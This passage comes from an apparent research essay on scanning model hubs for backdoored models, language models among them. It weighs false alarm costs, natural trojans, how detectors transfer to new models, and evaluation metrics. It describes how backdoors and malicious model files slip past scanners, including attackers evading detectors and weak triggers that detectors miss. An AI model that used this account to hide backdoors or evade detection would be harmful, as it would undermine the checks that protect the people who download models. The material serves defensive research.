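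The evidence on robustness, however, suggests that a detector might raise fewer false alarms on hub models. The clean models that at least half the teams misjudged had tended to receive more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. Most hub models have probably had little of this training. Training data also mattered in some rounds. In round 5, half of the commonly misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. A detector may therefore react to unusual training as well as to bad training, and hubs contain many models with each.

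### Is a working natural trojan a false alarm?

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 ordinary models and found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering about 1% of the picture caused 94% of test images to be classified as a class the researchers had chosen. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of reviews.

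They argue that an attacker can exploit these weaknesses as easily as planted ones. Software also has accidental vulnerabilities, and nobody calls a report of one false. Liu and colleagues argue instead that natural trojans are unavoidable when two classes look alike, so nobody should blame a model's creator for them, and a scanner that reports them is giving false warnings.

Whether natural trojans should count as backdoors depends on the purpose of the scan. A company about to deploy one image classifier at a security gate would want to know about any patch that defeats it, whatever its origin. A hub's operator wants to find uploads that somebody has tampered with. Nearly every ordinary classifier has a natural trojan, so if we counted them, prevalence would be close to 100% and almost every alarm would be correct. But the operator could not remove every classifier, and the alarms would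 not help identify the malicious uploads. For a hub scan, it makes more sense to keep counting models with only natural trojans as clean.

A detector could still tell planted triggers from natural ones if the natural ones were reliably weaker. To test this, Reese and colleagues searched for small patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers in round 11. Apart from rediscovered planted triggers, no patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They concluded that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's results. However, only one of that round's 108 clean models had been misclassified by at least half the teams, so the round may not have been a difficult case. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ordinary downloaded classifier worked 94% of the time.

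This also makes alarms harder to review, because a working trigger shows that a model has a weakness but doesn't prove that somebody put it there. A trigger may be clearer evidence of tampering in a language model, which is unlikely to learn by accident to answer a meaningless phrase with one particular long message. But very few researchers have studied natural trojans in language models, so we don't know how common they are.

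### Detectors on unfamiliar models

TrojAI's teams usually had labelled examples of the kind of model their detectors would be tested on. To see how much the detectors depended on this, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two. This was a fairly easy test, since all three rounds used image classifiers.

Detectors built for one round mostly did poorly on others. Those from the two teams that did well in round 2 generalized only slightly to round 3, and one of those teams' detectors did badly on round 4. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from both other rounds. Moving to another type of data was even harder, and adapting a technique from images to text took teams substantial work.

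These comparisons used cross-entropy rather than AUC, so some of the detectors may still have ranked the models fairly well. But a hub scan needs a threshold chosen in advance, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the threshold will still work. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99, normally distributed scores and a threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% on the benchmark. If every model on the hub, clean or backdoored, scores one standard deviation higher, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. However, the threshold is now 2.09 standard deviations above the average clean score instead of 3.09, which raises the FPR to 1.8%. In 3 million models, the detector would raise 55,000 false alarms instead of 3,000.

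A hub needs a strict threshold to keep its FPR low, but the stricter the threshold, the more a change in the models multiplies the FPR. If the benchmark FPR were 0.01%, the same shift would multiply it by 33, and the expected 300 false alarms would become about 9,800.

Sometimes the ranking fails as well. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors that feed a model specially chosen inputs and classify its answers. Both had learned from networks with one simple architecture. On other networks with that architecture, their AUCs were 0.98 and 0.94. On three architectures they had not seen, the AUCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.56, about the same as guessing, even though every network recognised German traffic signs and the backdoors were of the same type. Some detectors that don't learn from example models have a similar weakness. The scanner in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using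 Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) has settings that users must retune for each new architecture.

In TrojAI's own analysis, Reese and colleagues found that teams' detectors did worse on newer architectures. Well-known architectures and datasets often made little difference to a detector's accuracy, but the teams had usually been able to prepare for those architectures.

Training settings had a clearer effect. Detection accuracy varied significantly with the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and the number of passes through the data. In a round on Windows malware classifiers, the selected detectors correctly classified 61% of models trained at a learning rate below 0.001 and only 50% of the others. These detectors were weak overall, with an average AUC of 0.72. Still, people who upload models to a hub choose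 these settings freely, and a detector's developer cannot test every combination.

The benchmark whose models most resemble current language models produced some of the worst results. In TrojAI's round of instruction-following models in October 2024, the detectors had AUCs below 0.6. Their cross-entropy losses were above 1.0, which is worse than reporting a probability of 50% for every model. Several teams had reached a perfect AUC six months earlier on the Llama 2 round, which was much smaller and easier. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.6 means a TPR of about 2.5% at an FPR of 1%. On a hub with 30 backdoored models and 30,000 false alarms, such a detector would probably find at most one of the backdoored models. The scanners published since then have done much better in their developers' own tests.

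A hub also has fine-tunes of fine-tunes, merges of several models and copies quantised in many ways. There seems to be no published measurement of how a detector's FPR changes across all of these, but there are reasons to expect it to change. Quantisation replaces weights with coarser values, which could change the statistics that weight analysis relies on. A merge mixes the effects of several training runs. Even ordinary fine-tuning can raise the FPR, as it did for Pasini and colleagues' detector.

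### Weak and evasive backdoors

Benchmarks also tend to use backdoors that work nearly every time, but an attacker may not need that reliability. If a trigger works on only 20% of inputs, an attacker who can use it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Fine-tuning and merging may also weaken a backdoor that a model has inherited, so some backdoors on a hub could be weak by accident.

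Reese and colleagues report two experiments on whether detectors can find weak backdoors. Both used models that had not met the requirements for the official tests. The first drew on the question-answering round of August 2023, which had required backdoored models to score above 0.75 for how closely their answers to triggered inputs matched the ones the attacker wanted. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers reran the teams' detectors on these models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that had done very well on strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the rest, so they had not simply specialised in strong ones.

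The second experiment used the Llama 2 round. The researchers found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of the required 95% success rate, and ran detectors on them from the four teams that had a perfect AUC on the official test. The detectors' results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

This may be because the leading detectors in that round looked for a memorised trigger or response, and a model memorises these less strongly when its backdoor is weakly trained. But 12 models are too few to be sure. For now, it would be unsafe to assume that a language-model scanner's TPR applies to backdoors that work only some of the time.

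Backdoors may also be easier to hide in some models than in others. Reese and colleagues found that very large networks doing simple tasks gave attackers more room to hide a backdoor. Many of the classifiers people make by fine-tuning a large pre-trained model fit that description.

Attackers who know how a detector works can lower its TPR further, as the winning attacks in the 2022 challenge showed. Evading a detector may not even take much effort. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors that had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a TrojAI round. The detectors missed many backdoors trained differently from the benchmark's defaults. A hub's operator should therefore treat a benchmark TPR as an estimate for attackers who haven't tried to evade detection.

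Haselhorst and colleagues found, however, that an attacker could not suppress their method's warning signal without also weakening the hidden behaviour. The method compares a suspect language model with an imitation of it, and the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to avoid detection. They tested only one kind of evasion, so others might work better.

### What helps a detector transfer

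Some detectors did become more general. In the cross-round experiment, a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities improved with each round. By round 4, it had detectors that did well on models from rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on those from round 3. Reese and colleagues attribute such progress to experience with more types of model. In round 4, scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models, so they found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test set. The benchmark scores were therefore probably fair for models of the same kind, but a hub also contains many other kinds.

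Researchers can also design detectors to transfer to new architectures. Yang and colleagues added a component trained to make models with similar backdoors look alike to the detector, whatever their architecture. Across tests on 16,896 models, this improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tested a weight-analysis detector prepared with only half of the attack types, and it still had a high TPR and a low FPR. However, the preparation included every combination of architecture and dataset in the test, and the most useful weight statistics differed from one combination to another. The result is therefore good evidence that the detector can handle new attacks, but not that it can handle new kinds of model.

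A large share of the models on a hub are derived from a few well-known ones, which gives detectors an advantage they lack on many benchmarks. If the base model is public, a detector can compare it with the derivative and disregard whatever they have in common. This should remove some false alarms, because a natural trojan that the base model already had will appear in both. The comparison may not need the exact base model. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can start from a public model of a different family, and they tested it on suspect models from several families that had acquired their hidden behaviour through different kinds of training.

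Scans can still give wrong results when the base model is known. A fine-tune can learn a new natural trojan, and harmless changes can look suspicious once they accumulate. A backdoor already in the base model would cancel out of a direct comparison, so detecting it would require checking the base model by another method.

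## What does a false alarm cost, and what does a missed backdoor cost?

To choose a detector's threshold, we need to know how bad each kind of mistake is, even if we already know exactly how the detector would perform on a hub. No hub appears to have scanned all its models for backdoors in their weights, so the nearest real experience comes from scanning model files for malicious code.

### What file scanning has found

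By April 2025, Protect AI, which sells security scanners, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face. Its report *4M Models Scanned* lists 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, but it is unclear whether "models" here means repositories or versions. If it means repositories, Protect AI flagged 3.7% of those it scanned, and if it means versions, 1.2%.

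Most of the flagged models were probably harmless. Protect AI treats any code that could run as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise what their code does. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a search of 705,991 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or about 1 in 7,800. At that rate, 1.41 million repositories would contain about 180 malicious ones. Protect AI's flags may be reasonable for marking files that can run code, but they are a poor guide to which files are attacks.

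In March 2025, JFrog added its own scanner to the hub. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the scanner first looks for models that run code while loading, then a second system analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. In a press release, JFrog (2025) said this deeper analysis removed more than 96% of other scanners' false positives and found 25 malicious models that the others had missed. In a blog post the same day, JFrog (2025) made a different claim, that 96% of the hub's "unsafe" pickle flags were false. If 960 of 1,000 flags are false, and the second analysis removes 96% of those but keeps all the real ones, 38 false alarms and 40 real ones remain. The share of alarms that are real would rise from one in 25 to about one in two.

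JFrog sells scanners too, but academic measurements support its claim that most flags are false. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four existing file scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners raised 565 flags, and manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each correct flag. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked at model files in popular Hugging Face repositories and found that all 21 labelled "unsafe" were harmless.

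The accuracy of JFrog's own scanner is less well supported. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the scanner labelled harmless models "unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom Python code.

Ali and Case also built a scanner that runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. The scanner found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026, and another 105 among 224,000 that it scanned up to mid-August. Together, that is about 1 malicious model in 2,300, but Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware, or about 1 in 82,000. Many of the others were probably tests or demonstrations, which also account for some of the 91 models found in 2024. Serious attacks through model files, which are easier to carry out than weight backdoors,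 therefore seem about as rare as backdoors in the 1 in 100,000 scenario.

### Reviewers can read code but not weights

Many false alarms in file scanning are easy to resolve. A common cause of false alarms is getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs system commands, but models in the YOLO family of object detectors use it to fetch their own "forward" function, which runs the network. A reviewer can tell the two uses apart by reading the line of code. *Models Are Codes* reports 3,775 uses of getattr in model files, none of which turned out to be malicious.

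Software can do much of this reading. Qin and colleagues' scanner works out what a pickle file would do without running it, extracts the suspicious steps and uses a language model to judge whether they look like an attack. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%), taking about four seconds per file. PickleScan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's pickle check, wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless files it could scan. With one alternative language model, Qin and colleagues' scanner made no mistakes, but with another it missed 24 of the malicious files.

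An alarm from weight analysis might show that the weights in one layer are unusually spread out, but not what the model would do differently or on which inputs. The reviewer then has to search for a trigger, and the search may be inconclusive. If so, the hub has to choose between leaving a possibly backdoored model online and removing a possibly clean one.

Alarms from trigger inversion should be quicker to check, because they come with a candidate trigger that a reviewer can try on the model. A hub's operators might therefore prefer a detector that raises more false alarms if reviewers can dismiss each one in minutes.

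### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm most obviously wastes reviewers' time. Suppose it takes eight hours to investigate a weight-analysis alarm, including further scans, a comparison with the base model and perhaps an exchange with the publisher. The detector with an AUC of 0.99 and an FPR of 1% would raise 30,000 false alarms on the hub, which would take 240,000 hours to review, or 120 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the scan would flag 25 backdoored models, or one for every 9,600 hours spent on false alarms.

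With an FPR of 0.01%, the same detector would raise 300 false alarms, which would take 2,400 hours to investigate. It would find 10 backdoored models, or one for every 240 hours spent on false alarms.

New uploads would keep producing false alarms after the first scan. If the hub gains 2,500 models a day, an FPR of 1% means 25 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 25 full-time reviewers.

Eight hours per alarm is a guess. Reviewing code can be hundreds of times faster. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed an academic researcher and two members of the team that maintains PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. They estimated that an administrator could check an alert in about a minute and was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Checking 30,000 alarms at that rate would take 500 hours.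 If each alarm took eight hours, 20 minutes a week would be enough for two alarms a year.

PyPI began a trial of automated malware checks in 2020, but administrators had disabled them by 2022. The maintainers told Vu and colleagues that the checks were of little or no value because they produced so many false positives. The maintainers considered even a false positive rate of 0.01% too high, and wanted at most 0.001%, or less if the check could block an upload. A company such as Hugging Face could do more review than PyPI's handful of volunteers, but probably not 120 person-years of it.

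Computing costs are small by comparison. Running BAIT as a second test on all 30,000 flagged models would take 6,500 machine-hours, at 13 minutes per model. Fine-tuning a reference model for every flagged model would cost much more.

False alarms also harm publishers. Removing a clean model implies that its publisher did something wrong, and it may break software that downloads the model automatically. About 44,000 repositories receive nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, and a scanner with an FPR of 1% would flag about 440 of them by mistake. Vu and colleagues conclude that any check that blocks uploads needs an appeal process. A publisher accused of uploading malicious code can explain what the code does, but there is no accepted way to prove that a model's weights contain no backdoor.

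Finally, people learn to ignore warnings. According to JFrog's blog post, Hugging Face had marked more than 28,000 models as "suspicious" by March 2025, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and users had responded by ignoring the label. JFrog offered no data on users' behaviour, but warnings are common. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle-based files with scan results in popular repositories, and 34% of them had the label "caution".

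Many developers also use flagged models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database. They found references to 22% of them, in more than 5,000 code repositories. The references don't show that the developers saw the warnings. The most frequently referenced model was one Hugging Face uses to test its own software.

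Some of those who ignored a warning may have been right to do so. The flagged model with the most derivatives was YOLO11, an object detector. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that three scanners had flagged and found only the harmless use of getattr described above. People who have seen many warnings like this may also ignore one about a real attack.

Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, so an extra scanner can add false alarms but never remove them. If the hub treated weight scanners the same way, five scanners with independent errors and an FPR of 1% each would together flag 4.9% of clean models.

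### The cost of a miss

The harm from a missed backdoor depends on how many systems run the model, how likely an attacker is to get the trigger into one of them, and how much damage the model can then do. A backdoor that puts an advert in a chatbot's answer is a nuisance, but one in a coding agent that can run commands could give an attacker control of a company's servers.

Most models on a hub have few users, so a typical missed backdoor would probably do little harm. The PyPI administrators made a similar point about malicious packages, many of which had almost no downloads apart from automated copying. The administrators were willing to miss some attacks if the scanner raised almost no false alarms.

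However, a new model can spread quickly. Ali and Case found one malicious upload, disguised as a version of the small language model MiniLM, within an hour of its publication, when it already had 126 downloads. Another, which opened a connection that let the attacker control the victim's computer, had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. Some of these downloads were probably automated.

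A missed backdoor can also pass to derivatives. Among the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 136 had served as the base for a total of 419 derivatives, 43 of which were also flagged. One flagged text classifier had 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format. Even converting to safetensors would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

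Backdoors may also go unnoticed for longer than malicious code, which gives people more time to deploy the model and build on it.

A reassuring scan result can increase the harm from a missed backdoor. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes two malicious test models that Hugging Face labelled "safe", although none of its scanners supported their file format. Someone who sees such a label may skip other checks. If a hub published clean results from a weight scanner that missed half of all backdoors, some users could end up less safe than if it had published nothing.

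### The threshold that minimises cost

If we can put a number on each cost, we can work out which models are worth flagging. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra cost of missing a backdoor instead of catching it. Suppose that, given its score, a model has a probability *P* of being backdoored. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) · *A*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *P* · *M*. Flagging is cheaper when

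*P* / (1 − *P*) > *A* / *M*

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is backdoored. By Bayes' theorem, these are the odds before the scan, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times as common this score is among backdoored models as among clean ones. The rule is therefore to flag a model when

*L* > (*A* / *M*) · (1 − *p*) / *p*

For example, if one model in 100,000 is backdoored and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a model is worth flagging when *L* is above 100. At that threshold, the chance that the model is backdoored is only about 1 in 1,000.

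The ratio *L* in this rule belongs to one particular score, so it is not the same as TPR divided by FPR, which averages over every flagged model. With the normal distributions assumed earlier, a model exactly at the threshold *z* has

*L* = e^(*d* · *z* − *d*² / 2)

With an AUC of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01%, TPR divided by FPR is more than 3,000, but *L* is only about 920 for a model that just reaches the threshold. *L* at the threshold falls to 116 at an FPR of 0.1% and to 9.4 at an FPR of 1%.

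The table shows how many times as much as a false alarm a miss would have to cost to justify each threshold.

| Prevalence | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 86 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 860 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 8,600 | 1,100 |

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, an FPR of 1% makes sense only if missing a backdoor is at least as bad as 11,000 false alarms. If each false alarm takes eight hours to handle, that is 88,000 hours of work, or 44 person-years. An FPR of 0.01% makes sense only if a miss is at least as bad as losing 880 hours of work, which seems plausible for many models that people use.

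Loosening the threshold from an FPR of 0.1% to 1% would add 27,000 false alarms and find about eight more backdoored models, or one for every 3,600 extra false alarms. The average for the whole scan is 1,200 false alarms per backdoor found, which makes the looser threshold look better than it is.

The rule assumes reviewers recognise every backdoor they are shown. If they recognise only half, flagging a backdoored model prevents half the expected loss, so the required *L* doubles. The cost of a false alarm may also rise with the number of alarms, because reviewers run out of time and users stop paying attention.

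The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how common backdoored models are. The required *L* is about 1,000 times higher if 1 in 1,000,000 models is backdoored than if 1 in 1,000 is. The harm from a missed backdoor is uncertain too. The rule still helps exclude clearly bad thresholds, but a hub may have to start from the number of alarms its reviewers can handle, as the PyPI administrators did.

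### A hub operator and a single buyer

The rule does not depend on how many models are scanned, so a hub with 3 million models and a company checking one should use the same threshold if they face the same prevalence and costs. In practice, their costs are very different.

A company that plans to use a model in a critical system could lose a great deal if it misses a backdoor. A false alarm does the company relatively little harm, because it can investigate the model or pick another one without publicly accusing anybody. On the hub, by contrast, most models have few users, and each false alarm may harm a publisher.

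Suppose that 1 in 10,000 models has a backdoor in both cases, and that each false alarm wastes eight hours. Suppose also that missing a backdoor is equivalent to losing 80 hours for a typical hub model and 80,000 hours for the company. The table gives the best threshold for each case, using the detector with an AUC of 0.99.

| | Hub, typical model | Company, critical system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm | 10 | 10,000 |
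| Flag when *L* is above | 1,000 | 1 |
| FPR | 0.009% | 5% |
| TPR | 32% | 95% |

The company can accept an FPR more than 500 times as high as the hub can. An FPR of 5% means a one in 20 chance that the company spends a day on a clean model, but it would mean 150,000 false alarms on the hub. If the company has reason to think someone is targeting it and raises its estimate of prevalence to 1 in 1,000, it should accept an FPR of 17% to reach a TPR of 99%.

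Even so, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and an FPR of 5%, only about one alarm in 500 would be real, so the company's model would probably not be backdoored. The alarm is a reason to spend a day on further checks or to choose another model.

A hub is in a similar position to the company when it scans its most popular models, because one missed backdoor could affect thousands of users. The cost rule therefore sets a lower threshold for these models than for the rest.

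Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested this difference between a repository and a company with a detector for malicious Python packages. They ran it on about 92,000 packages from PyPI and on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used, both over the same 37 days. They chose a strict threshold for PyPI, with an FPR of about 0.1%, and a loose one for the company, with an FPR of about 10%, both measured on PyPI packages.

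| Packages scanned | Threshold | Malicious packages found | False alarms | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | strict | 92 of 216 | 81 | 2.2 |
| PyPI | loose | 196 of 216 | 9,152 | 247 |
| Company | loose | none present | 46 | 1.2 |

At a minute per alert, PyPI's administrators would have spent about 29 hours a week checking alerts with the loose threshold, but they were willing to spend only 20 minutes. With the strict threshold, they would have spent about 15 minutes a week on false alarms but missed more than half of the malicious packages. The company could use the loose threshold and still have only about one false alarm a day. Nobody attacked any of its packages during the test, so the results don't show how many attacks the loose threshold would have caught there.

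## Which metrics would fit deployment?

PyPI and the company needed very different thresholds, so each needed a detector that worked well at its own threshold. AUC doesn't measure this, because two detectors with the same AUC can have very different error rates at a given threshold.

### Two detectors with an AUC of 0.97

Suppose one detector, the specialist, recognises one common kind of backdoor almost perfectly. It gives 40% of backdoored models a top score that only 1 in 10,000 clean models reaches, but it has to flag 10% of clean models to catch the rest. A second detector, the generalist, is moderately good at finding every kind of backdoor. Even its highest scores are fairly weak evidence, but it catches every backdoored model by flagging only 6% of clean ones. Between these points, each detector's TPR rises linearly with its FPR.

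| FPR | False alarms in 3 million models | TPR, specialist | TPR, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 40% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 46% | 17% |
| 5% | 150,000 | 70% | 83% |
| 10% | 300,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each ROC curve falls short of a perfect AUC by a triangle in the top left corner of the plot. The specialist's triangle is 0.6 high and 0.1 wide, and the generalist's is 1 high and 0.06 wide. Both triangles have an area of 0.03, so both AUCs are 0.97. The curves cross at an FPR of about 3.7%.

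If 30 of the hub's 3 million models are backdoored, the specialist finds 12 of them and raises 300 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the generalist would probably find none. This difference hardly affects the AUC, because nine-tenths of the ROC plot's width lies above an FPR of 10%, where the hub would have more than 300,000 false alarms.

### TPR at a low FPR

The simplest alternative is to report the TPR at one FPR that is low enough to be useful. At an FPR of 0.01%, the specialist has a TPR of 40% and the generalist 0.17%.

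Researchers have already made this change for membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple attack that guesses an example is a member when the model's error on it is small. The attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to identify members.

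Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low FPRs, and reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus for measuring attacks at low FPRs, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the full AUC as supplementary.

This metric requires many clean examples, which are much easier to get in that field than in backdoor detection. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 images that their network had not seen in training, so an FPR of 0.1% meant 25 false positives. For a backdoor detector, each clean example is a whole model. At an FPR of 0.01%, we would expect one false alarm in 10,000 clean models, so we can't locate the threshold reliably with fewer.

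The choice of FPR also matters. At an FPR of 5%, the generalist looks better than the specialist, although the generalist would be almost useless on a hub. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends looking at FPRs below the ratio of positives to negatives, which is 1 in 100,000 on our hub.

Some backdoor researchers report the TPR at a fixed FPR, but the FPR is 5% and the detectors look for triggers in individual inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this metric in tests on 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs. With the same metric, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports TPRs of 0% to 2% for a detector called BEAT. BEAT's developers had reported 100% on a different kind of backdoor.

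Papers on whole-model detectors usually give error rates at a single threshold. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does so for 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports accuracy, TPR and FPR. Accuracy would be especially misleading on a hub, where a program that never flags anything is correct on 99.999% of models. As of early December 2026, no benchmark for whole-model detectors seems to report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower.

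**Partial AUC** is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit. Dividing it by that limit gives the average TPR over the range. For FPRs up to 0.1%, the average is 38% for the specialist and 0.8% for the generalist. This average is more stable than the TPR at a single threshold, but it also requires many clean models, and the comparison between detectors still depends on the limit. With a limit of 10%, both detectors average 70%. Even with a limit of 0.1%, nine-tenths of the range is above 0.01%.

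### Precision has to be reweighted

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for TPR) over all thresholds. Average precision is the average height of this curve as recall goes from 0% to 100%. Precision depends on prevalence, so a curve drawn from a balanced test set shows the precision to expect in a collection where half the models are backdoored.

We can correct this without changing the test set by keeping the measured TPR and FPR at each threshold and putting the hub's prevalence into the precision formula. At a recall of 40%, the specialist's precision is 99.98% on a balanced set but 3.8% (12 out of 312) at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The table gives the results over all thresholds and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

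| Metric | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, balanced test set | 0.964 | 0.943 |
| Average precision, reweighted to 1 in 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.00017 |
| Best F1, balanced test set | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Best F1, reweighted to 1 in 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.00033 |

On the balanced set, the two detectors have almost the same average precision. After reweighting, the specialist's is more than 90 times as high. Reweighting also changes which detector has the higher F1 score. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that a change in prevalence can reverse rankings based on either F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve. They warn that researchers could choose whichever prevalence makes their own method rank first.

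Another option is to discard test examples until the proportions match the real ones, but Brabec and colleagues advise against it. They tested an image classifier on a dataset in which 1 picture in 1,000 showed an agama lizard, and wanted the curve for a prevalence of 1 in 100. Discarding negatives at random left 5,000 pictures, and the curves varied considerably when they repeated this 30 times. Reweighting uses every picture and avoids this source of noise.

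However, reweighting can't make up for a shortage of clean models. If a test produces no false alarms, the measured FPR is zero and the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. *EntropyScan* (2026), which tests a detector on 96 backdoored and 96 clean vision-language models, reports a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.973. With 96 clean models, the FPR could still be 3.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, only about 1 alarm in 3,200 would then be real. Researchers should therefore calculate precision from both the measured FPR and its upper bound.

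Nobody knows the prevalence of backdoored models on a hub, so a single reweighted number isn't enough either. Brabec and colleagues suggest fixing the threshold and plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic scale. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends showing the trade-off between precision and recall for several prevalences in one plot.

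### The dispute over precision-recall measures

Researchers also disagree about whether precision-recall measures are a better choice than ROC curves when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argue that they are. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has a higher AUC than another (0.875 versus 0.813) but a much smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.038 versus 0.514), because the other ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top. They also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve. So one detector can have the larger area under the ROC curve and the other the larger area under the precision-recall curve only if their curves cross.

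Saito and Rehmsmeier found such a disagreement among real programs that search for microRNA genes. On a test set with 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve was about twice RNAmicro's, 0.106 against 0.054.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure when positives are rare. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Many others cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve for showing how an algorithm performs but did not say that the area under it is better for choosing between algorithms.

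According to McDermott and colleagues, the two areas differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most. In the ten-model example from the first section, the detector ranked clean model D just above backdoored model E, and clean model F just above backdoored model G. Correcting either mistake raises the AUC by 0.04. Average precision starts at 0.903 and rises by 0.040 if we swap D and E, but only by 0.024 if we swap F and G, because F and G are lower in the ranking.

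McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody knows how a detector will be used, or when misses are the main concern. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, as when a laboratory chooses a few molecules for costly tests.

A hub is much like that laboratory, so their own advice supports using average precision there, provided it is reweighted. The metric suits a hub because reviewers can check only the highest-scoring models, not because backdoors are rare. A company checking one model may face equally rare backdoors and still care more about misses.

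McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the precision-recall area rises more when a detector improves on groups where positives are more common. If most known backdoors were in Qwen derivatives, a developer might raise average precision fastest by working on those and neglecting other families. Attackers could then switch to the neglected families, so a hub should also check recall for each family.

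### What reviewers can check

Reviewers have limited time, so a hub could simply measure how many backdoors they would find in the models they can check. If they can check *k* models out of *N*, the threshold has to satisfy

*N* · (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR) = *k*

With 1,000 reviews, the specialist finds 12 of the 30 backdoored models, for a recall of 40% and a precision of 1.2%. The generalist has about a 15% chance of finding any. With 180,000 reviews, the generalist would find all 30 and the specialist 23. Computing this metric requires an assumed prevalence and the size of the hub. Precision among the top ten models of a balanced test set cannot replace it, because half the models in such a set are backdoored.

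Once a scanner is running, reviewers can measure its precision directly. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a scanner for security flaws in servers that connect AI models to outside tools. A manual check of 42 flagged findings for each type of flaw found an overall precision of 56% (95% confidence interval 50% to 62%), with a range of 17% to 93% across types. The study could not measure recall for all servers because the total number of flaws was unknown. On a model hub, planted backdoors could provide a partial estimate of recall.

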